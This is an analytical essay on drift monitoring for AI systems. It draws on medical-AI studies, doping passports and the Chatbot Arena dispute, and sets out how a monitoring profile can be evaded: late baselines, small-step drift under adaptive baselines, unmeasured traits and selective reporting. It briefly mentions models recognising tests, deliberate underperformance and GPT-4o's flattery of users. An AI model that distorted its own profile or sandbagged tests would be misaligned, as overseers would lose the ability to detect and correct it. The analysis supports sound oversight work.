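Medical researchers have begun to count the different kinds of flag separately. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) studied two publicly available AI models that look for five conditions in chest X-rays, including an enlarged heart. They altered the images in ten ways, such as blurring, rotating or brightening them, each at three strengths, which gave 30 altered sets of images and 60 tests across the two models.

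The researchers compared two monitors. One tracked the model's internal representation, the numbers from which its last layer calculates the answer. The other tracked only the scores for the five conditions. Each test compared 200 reference images with 200 altered ones and judged the difference by random regrouping, a method Gao and colleagues also used for language models. The nominal false-alarm rate was 5%.

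The internal monitor flagged 97% of the tests and the output monitor 52%. With unaltered images, each monitor raised an alarm in one or two of 30 comparisons, so chance can explain few of the flags. But 30 comparisons are too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. One alarm in 30 is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 17%.

The researchers made six changes that were certain to be harmless by shifting the model's internal numbers in a direction that the last layer ignores. Every output stayed the same, apart from tiny rounding differences. The internal monitor flagged all six changes and the output monitor flagged none. The internal monitor had detected real changes, but they could not affect any diagnosis.

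Tightening the threshold to lower the nominal false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% did not help much. The internal monitor still flagged 90% of the altered sets, and the output monitor flagged 42%.

The internal monitor also missed real changes, so oversensitivity was not its only problem. In a follow-up with two other models, the researchers shifted the output scores by fixed amounts. The output monitor caught all four of the larger shifts, which also made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The internal monitor missed all four, as well as the two smaller shifts. A developer that dropped the output monitor because the internal one raised more flags would have missed the changes that affected patients' results.

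Badea and colleagues then used the correct diagnoses to see which signals predicted harm. The average shift in predicted probability was the best guide to whether the probabilities had become less accurate, and the internal signals were no better than assuming average harm every time. When harm was measured instead by how well the model ranked patients with a condition above those without it, one of the internal signals had the smallest prediction error. Whether a flag counts as harmful therefore depends partly on how harm is measured.

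The image changes were artificial, and neither of the original models met the study's quality standard. The two follow-up models met the standard set for them and showed the same separation between internal changes and changes in output.

A monitor can also be built to ignore harmless changes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, created many slight variants of a model and measured how often they disagreed with the original. Unusually high disagreement on new cases suggests the model has become less reliable. On hospital records from 2018 onwards, where the patients had changed but the model's performance had barely fallen, the method raised few alarms.

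However, it often missed real deterioration when it had few cases. On a heart disease dataset from several hospitals, it detected the deterioration 25% of the time with 20 patients and 69% with 50, and the results varied widely between repetitions. The method also detects only changes that affect performance on a known task, which is a drawback for a broad profile.

Some changes can be detected only by looking at short periods. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, monitored a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients, using records of 143,049 patients in Toronto. They found no shift due to the COVID-19 pandemic when they compared the whole period with earlier years, but they detected one in April 2020 when they used a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

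But shorter windows mean more tests. Testing daily over their eighteen-month simulation would take about 550 tests, and at a 5% false-alarm rate, about 27 of them would raise a flag even if the population had not changed. These flags would tend to fall on consecutive days, because neighbouring windows share most of their patients. The researchers did not report how many of their flags were false.

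### Treating a flag as the start of an inquiry

One reply is that false alarms do little damage if nobody treats them as proof that something is wrong. In sport, experts review an abnormal blood profile before anyone accuses the athlete. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* similarly recommends that hospitals look for the cause of an alarm before deciding whether to correct anything.

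The reply works well for flags raised by chance, because the inquiry can begin with an automatic retest. If the 16 flagged measures from the earlier example are retested with four times as many runs, nearly all of the 6 true flags should return, but each of the 10 false ones has only about a 1% chance of returning. The retest adds about 6% to the number of runs used for the original 1,000 comparisons.

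A developer that plans to retest can also set a looser first limit. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the first round would catch about eight of the ten real changes instead of six, with about 50 false flags. The retest should leave fewer than one false flag. This recovers much of the sensitivity that a single strict limit would lose, provided the developer has measured the baseline well.

Retesting doesn't remove alarms raised by harmless changes or intended improvements, because those changes are real and will appear again. Someone has to look for their cause and judge their effects. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest first checking whether performance has worsened, then whether the patients or the measurements have changed, and finally whether the definition of a correct answer has changed. They also recommend a warning threshold below the one that requires action, so that a small departure can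 lead to closer monitoring instead of an immediate halt.

An inquiry also needs records. The platform that Luis and colleagues tested kept its raw monitoring data for 30 days. At one of the two trusts, the researchers extracted the data after that period, so they could not repeat the analysis and had to leave out two of their three kinds of monitoring. A developer will have the same problem if its data is deleted before it has worked through its flags.

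### The cost of review and the reviewers' attention

Pope and colleagues' method accepted 108 differences. If each took two hours to investigate, one person would need more than five working weeks. In hospitals, a single investigation may involve the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians.

Reviewing a flag is worth the cost if

p × H > c

where p is the probability that the flag marks a harmful change, H is the harm that the review would prevent, and c is the cost of the review. If p is 38%, the harm has to be only about 2.6 times the cost. If harmless changes reduce p to 1%, it has to be 100 times the cost. This would still justify reviewing almost any flag that might indicate a severe danger. But a team with a fixed number of reviewers can't act on every favourable calculation, and time spent on a change in formatting delays the review of something worse.

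Reviewers may also become less careful as flags accumulate. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, reports that clinicians accept fewer alerts when they receive them repeatedly. Filtering alerts can reduce the number that reach doctors while moving the work to other staff. Luis and colleagues found a different pattern when they asked readers to accept or reject the AI product's results in ten sessions over three months. Readers' agreement with the product stayed level at one trust but rose at the other, which the researchers take as a sign of growing reliance on it. The readers might also have learned when the product was right.

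A broader profile can lead a developer to find fewer problems, because the extra false alarms tire the reviewers. In an invented example, a narrow profile flags 60% of harmful changes and reviewers recognise 90% of those, so the developer finds 54%. A broader profile flags 75%, but reviewers recognise only 65% of those, so the developer finds about 49%. Developers could measure this effect by planting a few known harmful changes among the flags and counting how many the reviewers recognise.

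### Who decides that a change is harmful

Judging whether a change is harmful takes more than expertise, because people may disagree about which errors matter most. Roy and colleagues compare several uses of medical predictions. For a sepsis warning, they give priority to avoiding missed cases, because delay can be fatal. For a prediction that a patient will die in hospital, a false positive can also do serious damage, for example by prompting a premature conversation about ending treatment. A shift towards more warnings might therefore improve the first system but do harm in the second.

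Rotalinti and colleagues report that emerging guidance for medical AI makes manufacturers mainly responsible for monitoring drift. Regulators usually use audits and reporting duties to check that the manufacturer has a suitable process. This is practical because the manufacturer knows the system best, but the company deciding whether a change is harmful may also have to pay for a correction or delay a release. OpenAI faced such a decision when testers felt uneasy about the flattering version of GPT-4o, and it released the model.

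Outside reviewers would have less reason to dismiss a flag, though they would need access to the system and its records. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospitals log alerts for periodic review by a governance committee. A committee that meets every few months would be too slow for a chat model that a developer can update within days, so someone also needs the authority to restrict the model between meetings.

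Developers can decide in advance who will handle an unexplained flag, even though they cannot set a threshold for a harm nobody has imagined. Richard and colleagues propose making someone responsible for uncertainty that testing cannot resolve and stating when earlier test evidence expires. For an unexplained flag, this could mean giving one person a deadline to explain it and letting the model's existing approval lapse if the flag is still unexplained by then.

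## How a profile can be gamed

Someone who knows how a profile works may be able to change a system without raising an alarm. Developers have the most opportunity to do this, because they usually run the tests and decide which results to publish. Athletes have much less control over their biological passports, because they cannot choose which samples the laboratory counts.

An outside party may be able to influence the data used to build the baseline. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), a study of anomaly detectors that keep learning from incoming data, notes that an attacker might tamper with that data either to cause many false alarms or to make the detector miss an attack. The monitored AI system could also distort its own profile. Some models can recognise tests, as Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's 2025 framework lists deliberate underperformance in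 tests as a subject for research.

An unwanted trait can stay out of view in four ways:

- The observer records the baseline when the trait is already present.
- The system changes in steps too small to flag.
- The change affects something that nobody measures.
- Somebody takes or reports only the favourable measurements.

All four can also happen by accident, so finding one of them does not prove that anyone intended to deceive.

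### A baseline that already contains the fault

If a developer starts a profile after its model has learned to flatter users, the flattery will never appear as a change, and a later version that stopped flattering them would be flagged as anomalous. A developer that wanted to hide the flattery could delay the first measurement or find a reason to record a new baseline after the flattery began.

US medical device approval has a similar weakness. Under the 510(k) procedure, the Food and Drug Administration clears a device if the manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, known as the predicate. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that this comparison can show only that the new device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as the predicate. If the predicate was unsafe or ineffective, the new device may be too. The paper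 cites an estimate that 4.3% of devices relied on a recalled predicate.

### Change in small steps

The FDA's procedure also lets devices change a great deal over a series of comparisons. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a system for identifying illicit drugs that the FDA cleared in 1995. In 2005 the FDA cleared software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, with the drug test as the predicate. In 2008 it cleared a test that identifies where a tumour came from, with the autoimmune software as the predicate. All three products use a computer to compare a sample with a database, but few people would consider a drug test a sensible baseline for a cancer test.

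An adaptive baseline can permit the same kind of gradual change. Suppose a monitor updates its baseline after each release as follows:

new baseline = old baseline + 0.2 × (new value − old baseline)

Each new value has a weight of 0.2. The monitor sets its 99% limits at 2.58 standard deviations either side of the baseline. The example ignores noise in the baseline itself.

Now suppose the marker rises by 0.1 standard deviations with every release. The baseline falls behind at first, but it moves further at each update as the gap grows. Once the gap reaches 0.5, each update moves the baseline by 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, which matches the marker's rise. The gap therefore never exceeds 0.5, and the chance of a flag stays near 2% per release. After 40 releases the marker has risen four standard deviations, but the monitor has raised fewer than one flag on average.

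The athlete biological passport's formula is less vulnerable to a long, steady drift because it gives each new value less weight as the record grows. After 40 releases, its baseline would be about two standard deviations behind the current value, and flags would become increasingly common. But athletes usually have far fewer samples than that, and small doses of EPO have raised total haemoglobin by 10% without triggering a flag. An AI developer might also prefer a constant weight, so that the baseline keeps up with a product that is meant to change.

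The usual remedy is a cumulative sum, which adds up small departures from a fixed baseline:

S = max(0, previous S + deviation − 0.5)

Here the deviation is the number of standard deviations by which the new value exceeds the baseline. Subtracting 0.5 pulls S back towards zero while nothing has changed, and replacing negative totals with zero prevents a run of low values from hiding a later rise (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). The amount subtracted should be half the change one most wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a change of one standard deviation. A second sum detects falls in the same way.

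The table follows the drifting system with both methods, again ignoring noise. The monitor flags the cumulative sum when it passes 5.

| Release | Total change (standard deviations) | Gap from the adaptive baseline | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.48 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.49 | 12.0 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 63.0 |

The sum first passes 5 at release 15. If the monitor kept the fixed baseline but judged each value separately, the drift would not reach the 2.58 limit until release 26, although a chance fluctuation might well push a value past it sooner.

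*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives average detection times for a sudden, lasting change in a marker. A cumulative sum with these settings takes about 10 measurements to detect a change of one standard deviation, while a limit of three standard deviations on single values takes about 44. The cumulative sum also raises fewer false alarms, about one every 465 measurements instead of one every 370. The single-value limit is slightly faster at detecting a change of three standard deviations, taking 2.0 measurements instead of 2.6, so it makes sense to use both.

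The chapter also uses a weighted average with a weight of 0.2, but compares it with a fixed target. This comparison detects the smaller change as quickly as the cumulative sum does, so a weighted average hides drift only when it is the baseline.

Even 15 releases may be too long to wait. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and at that pace 15 releases would take about three years. The developer can shorten the wait by measuring more precisely. Four times as many runs would halve the chance variation. The same drift would then be 0.2 standard deviations per release, and the sum would pass 5 at release 10.

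The disadvantage of a fixed baseline is that intended improvements trigger the cumulative sum too. If a developer's work on mathematics raises a score by one standard deviation per release, the sum passes 5 at the fourth release and keeps growing. The developer can measure deviations from a forecast instead, but whoever sets the forecast can include the drift in it.

Resetting the baseline creates the same loophole. If the developer adopted a new baseline every ten releases, the sum in the example would reach only 1.5 before each reset and never raise a flag. Each reset would look reasonable by itself, as the FDA's comparisons presumably did.

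False alarms can also become more common if errors carry over from one measurement to the next, for example because the same flawed judge scores several releases. In an example from Bourazas, a one-sided sum that should raise a false alarm about once in 200 measurements raises one about once in 38 when successive values have a correlation of 0.5.

### Change that the markers do not show

BALCO's skin cream raised testosterone while keeping its ratio to epitestosterone steady. An AI developer could similarly train a model until its tracked scores looked normal, without removing the behaviour those scores were meant to reveal. A score can also rise without the broader improvement people take it to represent.

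*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of the second problem. The researchers studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They retrained a model several times with the same training budget but different amounts of data from the site. When the share of that data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits for other tasks were limited.

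LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model judging the answers. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much the same training would help with human voters. It does show that a model can improve greatly on one measure but little on others, and a profile containing only ArenaHard would have recorded a large gain in ability.

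### Publishing only the best result

*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly criticises some companies for testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues examined records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The later conference version adds that the provider with 27 private versions then publicly released one model, which ranked second.

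Testing many versions raises the best score even if none is better than the others, because each score depends partly on which users happen to vote. The highest of 27 scores will usually belong to a lucky version. If the versions differ, the highest score will also tend to belong to one that suits the site's users particularly well.

To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap. Chance could easily produce a 17-point gap, but a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from it. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large, so at least part of it probably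 reflected a real difference between the versions.

Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree most about the size of the advantage. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary elsewhere in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for only 10 versions. LMArena objects that the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and that they chose this figure arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. On the scale usually used for such ratings, a model with a 50-point lead over another wins about 57% of their contests, and one with an 11-point lead wins about 52%.

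These estimates partly measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note criticising the simulation, describes a test that isolates the effect of luck by using identical submissions. New votes correct for luck, but they do not remove the advantage of choosing among versions that really differ, because the chosen version will keep winning more votes. LMArena regards this selection as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models.

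A developer can distort a profile by testing many versions of a system and publishing only the best score. Suppose a developer tests one version in spring and it scores 1200. In autumn it tests 27 versions, whose scores also average 1200 with a standard deviation of 20, and publishes the best, at about 1240. The profile then shows a gain of about 40 points, although the average version is no better than before. To interpret the gain, an observer would need to know how many versions the developer tried and what the others scored.

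Another problem with Llama 4 was that Meta had submitted a version of Maverick customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. The score was a real measurement of the customised version, but not of the one the public could download. The operators published more than 2,000 of the model's contests for review and added the public version to the leaderboard.

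Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena depends on the leaderboard's reputation. They also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say only a few favoured companies knew they could test many private versions. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as the site had room for.

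LMArena has since changed some of its rules. By September 2025, its policy was to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model received enough new votes after release. The site is now called Arena, and its April 2026 policy adds a rule for models ranked shortly before their public release. The provider must confirm in writing that the ranked and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if they differ.

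These rules address luck and some substituted versions. Arena still lets providers test several anonymous versions, receive the results privately and withdraw versions before testing ends. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and setting a public limit, such as three private versions at a time. Willison objected that an earlier response from the leaderboard did not address how providers can select among versions. He argued that unpublished scores encourage gaming and hide useful information about how well companies are doing.

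### Fixed and adaptive baselines together

Keeping a fixed baseline alongside an adaptive one is the most direct protection against changes made in small steps. The adaptive baseline can still catch sudden changes in a product that has legitimately moved far from its starting point. To prevent the gradual resets described above, the developer should record who approved each new baseline and keep comparing new releases with the original.

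This does not fix the other three weaknesses. If the model already flattered users when the developer recorded the fixed baseline, keeping that baseline for years will not reveal the problem. Comparing the model with either baseline will also miss any quantity that nobody measures and any result that somebody leaves out.

### Unannounced and changing tests

A developer can prepare a model for a known test, so an evaluator might test without notice and change some of the questions each time. This makes it harder to submit a specially prepared version, and harder to hide a change in something unmeasured, because the developer can't be sure what the next test will measure. An outsider can test a public model this way cheaply, as Gao and colleagues did with hosted Llama models. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation, so the developer usually has some warning.

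New questions do not reveal a fault that was already in the baseline. They can also make small changes between models harder to see, as happens when a new test replaces a saturated one. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping some old questions or by giving the new ones to older models as well. Unannounced testing offers little protection against a model that can recognise a test from its content.

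Evaluators often keep questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation process. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions or to check whether one developer had better access than another. An evaluator could reduce these risks by publishing questions once it has replaced them.

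### Independent measurement

An outside evaluator can prevent selective reporting if it chooses which version to test and publishes every result. Chatbot Arena's voters were independent of the developers, but selective reporting was still possible because the developers chose which versions to submit and did not have to reveal all the scores. For public models, however, Arena does not let a provider pause or end testing once it has begun, and it publishes the score when testing is complete.

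An independent evaluator may still start too late, use an adaptive baseline that follows the drift, or choose the wrong markers. It may also depend on the developer for access and for what it can publish, as METR did at Anthropic.

### Archived models and records

If a developer keeps frozen copies of its models, investigators can later measure something that nobody thought to measure at the time. They can also compare the current model with a much older one, which reveals drift even if each step was small. If the archive goes back far enough, it may contain a version from before the unwanted trait appeared, so keeping frozen copies is the only one of the four remedies that can correct a baseline recorded too late.

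Investigators can put new questions to an archived model, which makes it more useful than an athlete's stored sample. For an agent, the archive has to include the instructions, tools and stored memory as well as the model's weights, or the copy may behave differently from the system that people used. It also needs records of what the agent did, because rerunning the agent will not reproduce every past action.

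Public archives are often incomplete. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had effectively retired 205 of its 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired. The site now publishes a list of retired models, which shows which comparisons have ended but does not restore access to the models.

A developer could also be selective about what it archives. To make this harder, it could give an outside organisation a copy of each model at release, or publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files. An investigator could later use the fingerprint to check that an archived model was the one released. The fingerprint would not help if the developer had deleted the model, and an archive that began after the trait appeared would still contain no version without it to compare against.
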